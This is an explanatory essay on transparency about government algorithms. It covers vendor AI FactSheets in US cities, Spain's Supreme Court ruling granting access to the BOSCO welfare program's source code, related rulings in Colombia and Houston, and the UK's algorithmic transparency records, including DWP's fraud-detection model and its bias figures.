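A lawsuit can make an agency release only the documents it has, and an agency that buys an algorithm may have very few. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman approached 42 US agencies for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues note in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) that these agencies generally lacked even basic facts, such as what data a system was trained on and which details about a person it used.

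Buyers could address this by getting the information from vendors before they sign a contract. Hundreds of American cities, counties and states now share a standard form for requesting it, the AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues examined how vendors fill in the form.

### The form and the registry

When staff in San José, California, asked vendors about privacy and data use in 2023, the vendors were hesitant to answer, and officials elsewhere had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met that November to form the GovAI Coalition. A vendor can ignore one small city, but not hundreds of governments that all want the same form. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* describes this pooled buying power as the Coalition's main strength.

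The Coalition published the form in March 2024 and likens it to the nutrition facts on a food packet. The FactSheet is less standardized than a nutrition label, because food makers must report set quantities in set units, while vendors answer in their own words in open text boxes. The vendor writes the whole form, whereas in Britain government agencies write the public records of their algorithms.

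Some of the 23 questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* are pointed. Vendors have to state whether they obtained all their training data legally, what biases the tool exhibits, what kinds of errors it makes and in what conditions, and whether the agency may read any study of its accuracy. But none of the questions covers how long the vendor will keep residents' data or who else will receive it. The closest is about how often the vendor adds data to its training set. A city that relied on the sheet alone could learn more about the product's training data than about what will happen to its residents' records.

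Agencies can use the FactSheet in two ways. One is during a purchase, when the procurement officer requires it and the agency's AI reviewer checks whether the product meets the agency's needs. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) also offers a contract addendum that requires the vendor to supply a FactSheet and keep it current. The other is through a registry, where vendors submit FactSheets without waiting for a tender and agencies browse for products. An early intake form, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*, included a pledge to share information proactively so that agencies could be open with their communities.

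The registry was at first meant for member agencies, but the GovAI Coalition warned vendors in an earlier template, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, that the information they provided "may be made publicly available". The Coalition now maintains a public, searchable registry, which Kuehnert and colleagues describe as effectively a marketplace.

The Coalition aimed to have 200 sheets in the marketplace by March 2025, but slides from that August list "50+" for a membership of more than 850 agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Vendors may use the form more widely than this count suggests. Kuehnert and colleagues write that hundreds of vendors have used it, so many sheets have presumably gone straight to a buyer. A resident who wanted one of those would have to know about the purchase and request the sheet.

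### How 39 sheets scored

Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. They rated each topic from 1 to 3 using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. On performance, for example, a vendor scores 1 for reassurance without specifics and 2 for partial information, such as a result with no account of the method. To score 3, the vendor must give the method, the results, who ran the tests, and when it will update and repeat them. Two researchers scored the sheets separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

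| Topic | What the form requests | Scores of the 39 sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The system's function and setting, and where it performs poorly | 16 scored 3, the best result of the four topics |
| Governance | How the vendor monitors problems; its policy on responsible AI | Most scored 1 |
| Training data | What data the vendor used, and whether it had the right to | 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and 7 scored 3 |
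| Evaluation | Performance measures, current results and any independent study | 21 or 22 scored 1 (the paper gives both figures); no answer on performance scored 3 |

When asked about governance, many vendors left fields blank, supplied broken links or wrote that their processes were still in progress. They were much more forthcoming about intended use, perhaps because explaining what a tool does helps to sell it.

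The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the answers are true, and the Coalition's own review mostly checks that a sheet is complete. The reviewers who scored the sheets were specialists in AI evaluation, so a purchasing officer would probably learn less from them.

Even a 3 is not a very demanding standard. In one answer on training data that received a 3, a company selling a writing assistant said it trains on a random sample of text from free accounts, after removing identifying details. This is useful to a city because it suggests that text from paid business accounts is not used for training. It would matter more to people with free accounts, whose writing helps to build a product that governments buy, but they are unlikely to look for the explanation in a registry for public purchasers.

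### Why a figure of 90% can be useless

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the product is a chatbot for residents, and the company tested it on 100 questions. The chatbot correctly answered all 80 questions about opening hours and rubbish collection, and 10 of the 20 about eviction and benefits. The company can truthfully report 90%, but a tenant facing eviction has an even chance of a wrong answer. To interpret the figure or compare it with another vendor's 90%, a buyer needs to know which questions the company asked, who marked the answers and what counted as correct. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available test set.

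Of the 21 FactSheets that reported no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number for it. Another vendor answered the question with time savings, claiming that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. That may well interest a short-staffed department, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

Answers about training data had similar gaps. A company selling software that detects objects in city streets wrote that its datasets were "collected with proprietary methods" and that it had exceeded the industry's best practice. A buyer would want to know which cities the pictures came from, what seasons and light they were taken in, and whether they included poor neighbourhoods. If the company had photographed mostly well-kept suburbs, its software might mistake an untidy but occupied house for an abandoned one.

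Some of the best answers on performance were unflattering. One company selling an internal chatbot reported 79.5% precision, against a target of 90%. The answer scored only 2 because it did not describe the test, but it gave buyers something specific to ask about.

### Advertisement, test and opening conversation

To find out why the answers were so thin, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They concluded that vendors use the form to advertise, agencies want to use it to judge whether a product is good enough, and both see it as a way to begin a working relationship. A company writing an advertisement will leave out the conditions in which its product fails, which an agency judging the product most needs to know.

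Conflict over disclosure exists within each side as well as between buyers and sellers. One vendor told the researchers that the form gave small companies exposure and that sharing more leads to better opportunities with governments, but also that anything written on it could go "right into your competitor's hands". Officials disagree about what they need to know. One said that training data was always on their mind because the technology puts women and people of colour at greater risk. A finance specialist in another city did not care about the programming and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. A vendor that meets mostly buyers like the finance specialist has little commercial reason to describe its training data.

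One of vendors' two main reasons for withholding information was the fear that rivals would copy them. They regarded the instructions they wrote for a model and the ways they adjusted it as their main advantage, and they assumed that anything they sent a government might become public through a records request. This especially worried small firms without lawyers.

The other reason was that vendors did not have the information. Many build their products on a larger company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and cannot find out what data it was trained on. They could only guess at the answers to San José's questions about licensing. Brauneis and Goodman found agencies that knew too little about what they had bought, and some vendors now have the same problem.

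This second reason explains many of the gaps on training data, but it is a poor excuse for the lack of test results. A company can put 200 residents' questions to its own chatbot and count the mistakes without knowing how OpenAI trained the underlying model. Some vendors replied that performance depends on how each customer uses the product, which is true and is a good reason to test the product on the customer's own work before the customer pays for it.

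The results probably make the industry look more open than it is, because all the companies in the study had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, and those that never submit a sheet are unlikely to be more open. But none of the vendors interviewed came from a firm with more than 200 staff. A large company has lawyers to judge what it can safely release, and more buyers who could insist on an answer, so its sheets might look different.

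### Whether publicity emptied the answers

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that asking for voluntary, public answers limits what vendors will disclose. The interviews support this. Vendors wanted to use the public registry to advertise, since it may be the first place a customer sees their product, and they feared that competitors would see their published answers. One official said that a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship" had given a fuller, if imperfect, account.

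Companies were already reluctant to disclose information in 2023, before the registry existed, when San José approached them as an ordinary customer. Most of the agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted also had little information, years before there was a public form. Taking the registry offline would not remove companies' fear of records requests, because a sheet in a city's private files is still a government record. A blank field or a broken link more likely means that a company has no policy than that it is protecting a valuable one.

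Some of the 39 sheets were public and others restricted, so comparing them could have provided a better test, but Kuehnert and colleagues do not report the two groups' scores separately. That comparison would still need care, because vendors with more to hide might prefer the restricted list. Comparing registry sheets with those that vendors gave directly to a buyer during a tender would be more informative.

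Publishing the sheets may do the most damage when only some vendors are candid. The company that reported a figure of 79.5% appears in the same collection as one that claimed "high accuracy", and a hurried reader may prefer the second. Each vendor therefore has a reason to stay vague as long as its rivals can. Keeping the sheets secret would protect the candid company, but so would requiring every bidder to report the same measure on the same test, and residents could still read the sheets.

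Publicity probably made vendors vaguer about their methods, but it does not explain most of the missing information. An agency could keep the methods confidential and still publish the test results.

### Proposed remedies

The Coalition has been considering a stamp of approval for vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against awarding one based on the sheets alone. They advise cities to use the sheets to come up with follow-up questions, and to judge quality through independent audits, small trials and their own tests. They also suggest that governments tell one another how past purchases turned out. For vendors that use models built by others, several interviewees suggested a standard list of common models, so that a vendor could tick a box instead of trying to describe a system it did not build.

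They also warn lawmakers against assuming that compulsory self-reports would be much better, since a company can be required to answer and still say little that is informative. They suggest studying New York City's rules on hiring software, which prescribe a measure called the impact ratio that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A vendor that must report a specified ratio has less room for vague description.

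The paper's central recommendation is to treat the form as the start of a relationship. In TechBetter's *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan is blunter than the paper, writing that vendors "are not providing useful information for decision making". Dotan advises agencies not to expect everything at once, and to judge a sheet by whether it is informative enough to begin a conversation.

This advice is sensible for an official who has a vague FactSheet and can question the vendor directly, but it is less useful to residents, who are not part of that conversation. If a vendor explains over the phone that its chatbot struggles with questions in Vietnamese, the city learns this, but there may be no record for anyone else to request. A friendly relationship can also make it harder for officials to press a vendor or walk away from a deal.

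The Coalition's contract addendum is a partial solution. It requires a FactSheet and sets terms on performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and auditing. A city could use the early conversations to find out what it needs to know, then write the answers into the contract as commitments and require a test on its own residents' questions before the first payment.

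## Spain's BOSCO case and access to source code

A FactSheet gives a city only the vendor's description of a product. In Spain, the foundation Civio asked the government for a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. The program, BOSCO, decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poorer households, and Civio had found that it was turning away people who were entitled to the discount. After seven years of refusals, the Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour in September 2025.

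### How Civio found the errors

The ministry responsible for energy put BOSCO into service in November 2017. Someone who wants the discount applies to an electricity supplier, whose staff enter the household's details. BOSCO checks official records and reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result. The standard discount is 35%, or 50% for the poorest households, but the government has raised the lower rate to 42.5% until the end of 2026, according to MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the ministry's page for applicants.

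BOSCO gives no reason when it finds that someone does not qualify. This protects privacy, because a supplier should not know a customer's income, but applicants have no other way to find out why they were rejected.

Civio had built an online calculator from the published rules, and some users reported that it found them eligible although their supplier had refused them. Civio concluded that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting widows and demanding consent from large families when the rules did not require it. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, describes a retired widow who had applied on the basis of low income. She was entitled to the discount as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO automatically rejected her.

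Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount by July 2019, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The previous government had expected 2.5 million recipients. FSFE reports a smaller gap, with about 1.5 million recipients out of 4.5 million. Faulty software cannot explain the whole gap, and Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections.

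### Refusals from 2018 to 2024

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the national transparency council in November. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, and that releasing any of the material would endanger security, personal data and the state's intellectual property.

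The council largely disagreed. On 18 February 2019 it ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. Civio received a "functional analysis" of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio went to court for the code in June 2019.

A judge in Madrid rejected the claim on 30 December 2021, holding that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that anyone wrongly refused could appeal. The judge also accepted that releasing the code would endanger public security. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) pointed out that the council had dismissed this argument. The National Court upheld the decision on 30 April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay costs.

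By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the council had changed its position on algorithms and withdrawn, so the government's lawyers defended the council's 2019 decision alone. The judges heard the case on 8 July 2025 and voted on 9 September. Their judgment is dated 11 September, though Civio dates it 9 September, the day of the vote.

### The Supreme Court's answer to each objection

The government had given more reasons for secrecy as the case went on. The table shows how they changed, as set out in the judgment of the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo), *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

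| Objection | Council, 2019 | Lower courts, 2021 and 2024 | Supreme Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Accepted, for the code only | Accepted | Valid, but outweighed |
| Security | Rejected; the ministry had barely explained it | Accepted | A real but general risk; outweighed |
| Personal data | Rejected | Accepted as part of the security risk | The code contains none |
| Inspection work, economic policy and confidential decision-making | Not raised | Accepted | Unfounded; nobody had explained why they applied |

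The court rejected some of Civio's arguments. Civio objected to the government raising new grounds in court, but the judges held that either side may do so. Digital Freedom Fund's *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain* sets out Civio's argument that software like BOSCO works in practice like a law. Spanish copyright does not cover laws or official decisions, but the court held that BOSCO only checks whether people meet rules set elsewhere, so the state owns copyright in it.

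Copyright alone did not justify withholding the source code, because Spain's transparency act allows officials to withhold information only where doing so is justified and proportionate. Copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment. The state had created BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market, so the court gave little weight to the risk of someone copying it. Cofone and Strandburg reach much the same conclusion about systems that an agency builds itself. The reasons for disclosure were that the discount protects people who cannot afford to heat their homes, that Civio wanted to check whether the program followed the law, and that no independent authority in Spain was doing so.

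The court accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried security risks, since it could not reopen questions of fact, but it criticized them for never weighing those risks against anything. The National Cryptologic Centre had said in an expert report that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if this were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program. They added that openness can also improve security, because officials take more care and outsiders notice flaws. They cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

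The judges also rejected the government's claim that BOSCO was merely a tool and that officials made the decisions. Suppliers simply pass on its result, and in 2024 Spain's data protection agency had classed it as making automated decisions. A fault in BOSCO can affect many applicants, unlike a clerk's mistake, and the court called this a "multiplier effect". The court concluded that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only someone with the code could check precisely whether it followed the rules.

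### The risk to a live system

The government's technical arguments were better than Civio (2025) suggests when it calls them "bizarre". BOSCO connects to databases that record income, disability and whether someone is a victim of gender violence. The ministry's IT official warned that an attacker could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about and use it before the ministry had any defence. If an attacker exposed the records of a woman hiding from a violent partner, repairing the software afterwards would not make her safe. Criminals also commonly use hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency, though Civio mocks the official's warning that intruders might do this on the ministry's computers.

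The Supreme Court was right that a risk common to all software cannot justify a blanket refusal, but its reassurances are less convincing for a system already in use. It said officials can usually foresee the risks and design against them, but BOSCO's programmers may never have expected outsiders to read their work. Radar COVID is also an imperfect comparison, because a contact-tracing app, unlike BOSCO, does not need to consult people's tax records.

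The ministry could reduce the danger by having independent testers examine the code, remove any passwords and fix serious flaws before its release, under a firm deadline. It could also separate the instructions that decide eligibility from those that handle logins and database connections. Civio asked for only the eligibility instructions as a fallback, but the first judge rejected this request because it came too late in the case. At the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers objected that Civio had not identified which parts would be safe to release, which would have been hard to do without seeing the code.

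### Whether the government handed over the code

The judgment obliges the government to give Civio access to the code but does not order its publication. The court suggested that officials could limit the risk to their copyright by forbidding Civio to share the code or use it for other purposes, or by requiring confidentiality. Such terms would let Civio look for errors but could prevent other programmers from checking its findings.

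At the end of 2025, Civio still did not have the code. Its case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the functional analysis, the test cases and several court documents, but neither the code nor any findings from it. So the public does not know whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio found without seeing the code.

Civio's lawyers can use the judgment beyond the BOSCO case. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for legal work on digital rights, described a €25,000 grant to Civio. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio will record which public bodies are not complying with the ruling, request information about algorithms in areas such as social security and public employment services, and choose two or three cases that could go to court.

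The scope of the precedent is debatable. In *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), Civio interprets it as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court was more careful about source code, saying that transparency may "sometimes" require access to it. An agency whose program gives reasons for its decisions, or only advises a human official, could argue that its case is different.

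### What a reader can learn from the code

A simplified version of one of BOSCO's rules shows why the documents Civio received might not be enough. Suppose a household qualifies if its income is no more than €12,600 a year, or if the applicant receives the minimum retirement pension, whatever the household's income. A programmer could write the rule like this:

```
eligible = (income <= 12600) or minimum_pension
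```

Another programmer might have the program check only the ground on which the person applied:

```
if ground == "low income":
    eligible = (income <= 12600)
elif ground == "pensioner":
    eligible = minimum_pension
```

Carmen, a hypothetical widow, has an income of €14,000 from the minimum pension and a little rent. She applies for the discount on the basis of low income, and gets it under the first version but not the second.

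A functional analysis might contain only the statement that the program "checks the applicant's income and pension", which is true of both versions. The test cases might include a poor worker who applies on income, a pensioner who applies as a pensioner and a rich applicant who qualifies on neither ground, and both versions would pass all three. Someone reading the second version could spot the fault in minutes, and would know that it affects everyone in Carmen's position. A careful description can miss this kind of mistake, though BOSCO's real fault may have a different cause.

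Even a perfect copy of the code would leave much unexplained. If the social security database recorded Carmen's pension under the wrong category, the first version would refuse her too. A supplier's employee might mistype her details. The income limit might be stored in a separate settings file, or the ministry might be running a newer version than the one it released. Only the ministry's records would show how many people were wrongly refused. Anyone can find the €12,600 limit in the published rules, and whether it is fair is a political question.

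The government also argued in court that, because the eligibility rules are public, a rejected applicant can prove she meets them without knowing anything about software. Civio found the first errors without the code. But Carmen would have to suspect a mistake, work out which rule BOSCO had misapplied and complain to a consumer office, all to recover a discount on her electricity bill. Listing the condition she had failed on each refusal would help her more than the source code. The code would be more useful to an organisation like Civio, which could find a fault once on behalf of everyone it affects.

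### Why a machine-learning model is different

BOSCO's programmers wrote its rules themselves. In a machine-learning model, programmers write a general procedure, and the computer sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by finding patterns in past cases. Suppose the ministry replaced BOSCO with a very simple model that calculates a score:

```
score = 50 - 3 * income_in_thousands + w * widowed
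eligible = score > 0
```

Here `widowed` is 1 for a widow and 0 for everyone else, and training determines `w`. If `w` is 0, Carmen scores 50 minus 42, or 8, and gets the discount. If `w` is minus 10, she scores minus 2 and is refused. The code is the same in both cases. If the ministry had trained the model on BOSCO's past decisions, including its wrongful refusals of widows, `w` could well be negative even though nobody had decided to penalise them.

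Large models have millions or billions of parameters, and usually no single one represents widowhood, so an auditor usually can't learn how a model treats widowed applicants by asking for one value. The auditor would learn more by running the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they are widowed, and by examining the training data and the error rates for each group. A government could therefore comply with an order to release the source code and still reveal very little about how the model treats people.

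Disclosing a welfare model would also raise a privacy objection that doesn't apply to BOSCO's code, which contains no personal data. The model's training data would consist largely of real people's files, and large models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. That is a good reason to let an auditor test such a model in a controlled setting before anyone decides what to publish.

### Rulings in Colombia and Houston

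In judgment T-067 of 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld a citizen's request for the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app. Like the Spanish court, it treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right to public information and expected officials to justify secrecy in the particular case. CoronApp collected health information but, unlike BOSCO, did not decide who received a benefit, so the Colombian ruling supports access to a wider range of government software.

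European courts have ruled differently on access to source code. Since 2016, France has included source code among the government documents that can be released, though its courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer requested the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates and lost in court. The app is not used to decide anyone's rights, so the public interest in checking it was much weaker than in the BOSCO case.

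*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned a vendor's secrets, whereas the governments in the Spanish and Colombian cases were defending their own. The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate, from test results, how much each teacher had improved pupils' learning, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not reproduce their scores or check them for mistakes.

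The teachers argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something important, such as a public job. A federal judge in Texas allowed that claim to go to trial and dismissed the others. The judge reasoned that if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district should stop using the scores for such decisions, but SAS could keep its method secret. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores the teachers could not verify.

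This approach is useful for software that agencies rent from companies, where the Spanish ruling offers the weakest support for disclosure. The Supreme Court gave little weight to copyright largely because the state had created BOSCO and was not trying to sell it. A Spanish agency that rents a scoring tool could invoke the company's commercial interests, a separate exception in the transparency act that the BOSCO judges did not have to weigh. Under the Houston approach, the company could keep its code secret, but the agency might be unable to use the tool to refuse anyone a benefit. Before signing the contract, while the company still wants the sale, the agency can avoid that outcome by securing the right to inspect and disclose the parts of the code that determine its decisions.

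## The United Kingdom's algorithmic transparency records

Civio fought for seven years to see inside one program. A British scheme should make some of those fights unnecessary, because public bodies describe their algorithms without waiting for a request. Officials fill in a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), for each tool they use. The completed forms, or records, make up a searchable register on GOV.UK.

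### Who must publish and what a record contains

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and made it compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also applies the duty to arm's-length bodies, which do government work at some distance from ministers, if they serve the public or regularly deal with it. The prison and probation service is one example. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies, do not have to publish. A few councils and police forces publish records voluntarily. Camden Council in London, for example, has a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind with the rent.

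A tool needs a record if it is on trial or in full use and either has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public or interacts directly with the public. Software that only scores or sorts cases for an official can count. The requirement depends on how the technology is used. A department that converts old handwritten files into text for an archive needs no record, but it needs one if it uses the same software on application forms, because the software might misread some people's handwriting more often than others'. Models that forecast overall demand for a service normally need no record because they do not influence decisions about particular people.

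The form has two tiers. Tier 1 is a few sentences for the general public on what the tool does and why. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other specialists, and has dozens of fields on the tool's purpose, technical design, data and risks, and on the part people play in its decisions. If a company was involved, officials must give its name, registration number and role, the type of procurement procedure, and the terms on which the company could see data. The form has no field for the price or a link to the contract, so readers have to look for those in the procurement notices.

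Two fields cover data-sharing agreements, one for the data used to build a model and one for the data it uses in operation. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a one-sentence example answer in which an invented council confirms that it has an agreement with its supplier. A department could follow that example and still omit what the supplier may do with the data, when the supplier must delete it and who else may receive it.

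According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. A central team, now part of the Government Digital Service (GDS), checks that the language is clear and the fields are complete, but not whether the tool is accurate or fair.

### Exemptions and enforcement

Departments may withhold anything that they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the exemptions policy, officials should treat the full internal version of the record as if someone had requested it. They should publish whatever they would release and remove or generalise the rest. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing. They should give a vague answer rather than leave a blank, for example by describing the type of data instead of listing the sources. The policy also discourages broad claims of commercial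 secrecy and tells departments to warn bidders in the invitation to tender that they will have to accept this openness.

The scheme uses the Act's exemptions, which is convenient because officials already know them. But it does not include the Act's right to complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), so nobody can appeal against a blank field in a record. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that departments risk "marking their own homework". A determined reader can request the missing information under the Act and appeal if the department refuses, but the record is then useful mainly for showing what to request.

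No law requires departments to publish records, and there is no fine for failing to, so the government relies on its control of digital budgets. Under spending rules in force since February 2025, departments must publish a record for any relevant tool, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament a year later that a team must commit to publishing before it receives the money (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). This gives the government a good deal of leverage over new purchases but much less over tools it has already paid for, and a team that has made the commitment may still publish late.

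When a peer asked some years ago about the case for a legal duty, the government replied that the standard was "still evolving", according to Parallel Parliament. That answer was fair for a pilot but is weaker now that the standard is five years old and compulsory, because Parliament could require records by law and leave their format to guidance that officials can revise.

### From two records to 155

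The first two records appeared in June 2022, according to CDEI's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022). One described a tool that predicted people's risk from Covid-19 and the other a tool that suggests related pages on GOV.UK. By March 2024 there were only seven records. Computer Weekly reported that just eight of 32 organisations had told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard.

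The number of records had reached 33 by January 2025, after a burst of publication that winter. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), MPs complained that too few departments were reporting openly and that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The technology department agreed there should be more records. GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, and Trendall counted 125 in April 2026. The latest figure is 155, from *Document type*, a technical page on GOV.UK. The page already showed that number in June 2026, so either publication has slowed sharply since or the page is out of date.

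GDS's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified, and that this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The claim covers only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so it leaves out any that they overlooked or adopted later. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people deal with. A record counts even if a department has withheld much of its content.

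Outsiders cannot check the claim either. Murray told Parliament that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use across government. Without that total, nobody can tell whether the 155 records cover most of the tools or a small share. The figure also includes voluntary records from councils and police forces.

### What a claimant could learn about a fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model since 2021 to look for fraud in these requests. DWP published its transparency record for the model on 16 December 2025.

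Suppose Teresa, a 58-year-old Portuguese cleaner in Leeds, asks for an advance and it arrives a day late. If she found the record, she could get answers to some of her questions.

| What Teresa might want to know | What DWP published |
|---|---|
| Does a computer assess my request? | Yes; a model estimates the probability that it is fraudulent |
| Who built it? | No outside company took part |
| Who decides? | A member of staff reviews every request that the model rates as high risk |
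| What if DWP refuses? | She can appeal in the usual way or make another request |
| Which facts about me count? | "Claim characteristics", with no list |
| What past data did DWP use to build it? | Outcomes of earlier requests; the description, quantity and quality are withheld |
| Does DWP have data-sharing agreements for it? | Withheld, in both fields |
| How many requests does it score? | Withheld |
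| Did it flag my request? | Nothing, since a record describes the tool and not individual cases |

DWP withheld 17 of the 47 fields in Tier 2, including the model's name and version number. Each withheld field has the same short note citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. Section 31 is subject to the public interest test. DWP did not explain how it weighed the public interest for and against disclosure, although the exemptions policy includes a sample entry in which officials do so.

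Withholding the list of outside databases that DWP consults is defensible, since a fraudster who had it would know which lies DWP could check. But that risk does not explain why Teresa cannot learn whether a data-sharing agreement exists, or how long a recipient may keep her details. Withholding the scale of use seems pointless, because the record gives the number of advances paid in 2024–25 (1.4 million), and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model profiled about a million people in a year.

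DWP describes human review as the "ultimate safeguard". Staff receive the high-risk requests mixed with a control group, and DWP does not tell them the risk rating or that a model sent the case. This is a sensible way to stop them from simply trusting the model, but it also means they could not tell an applicant whether it had flagged her request. DWP also states that people make all payment decisions, but elsewhere in the record it refers to requests "approved automatically". Presumably it means that a person makes every decision to refuse.

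DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, but the record doesn't include the fraud rate for either the control sample or the flagged requests, so readers can't work out how many of the people flagged were honest. It would be 94 of every 100 if staff found fraud in 2% of the control sample, but only 25 of every 100 if they found it in 25%. The record also lists "measurable savings" without a sum. Trendall found a figure in a letter to MPs from Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, who put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP did not tell reporters whether that was more than the model had cost.

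Teresa would have to follow a link to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), to learn how the model affects people like her. DWP compared groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff refused after a flag |
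|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people of Teresa's age nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff were much less likely to agree with those flags. DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

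The result for foreign nationals is open to argument. Staff refused flagged requests from British and foreign claimants at about the same rate, so flags are about equally reliable for both groups, and one could call the model even-handed. But an honest foreign claimant is more than twice as likely to be delayed. If the model flagged 1% of British claimants and half of those flags were wrong, 50 honest people in every 10,000 British claimants would face a check, compared with about 115 in every 10,000 foreign claimants.

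DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, partly because the median delay for people it flagged and then paid was one day. This counts in the model's favour, but a median does not show how long the longest waits were, and a day matters to someone with no money for food. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. The record, published five months later, repeats the phrase "minimal concerns" but does not mention the differences or whether the retraining had taken place.

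Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP tested, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP might have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall. DWP did not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it.

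### How the model came to light

Campaigners already knew most of what was in the record when DWP published it. After DWP had refused many information requests, its accounts and an audit report gave the Public Law Project its first confirmation in July 2022 that the model existed (Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*). DWP later mentioned a fairness analysis in an annual report but withheld the results, arguing that they would help fraudsters understand the model (Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). In July 2024 the commissioner accepted a similar argument about other details of DWP's fraud models (ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

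In response to an information request, DWP released an 11-page internal analysis to the Public Law Project. The analysis showed "statistically significant" differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The charity took its evidence to the Public Accounts Committee. The committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP agreed to publish an analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The July 2025 assessment followed, with the kind of results that DWP had once considered too useful to fraudsters to publish. DWP still describes the model as effective.

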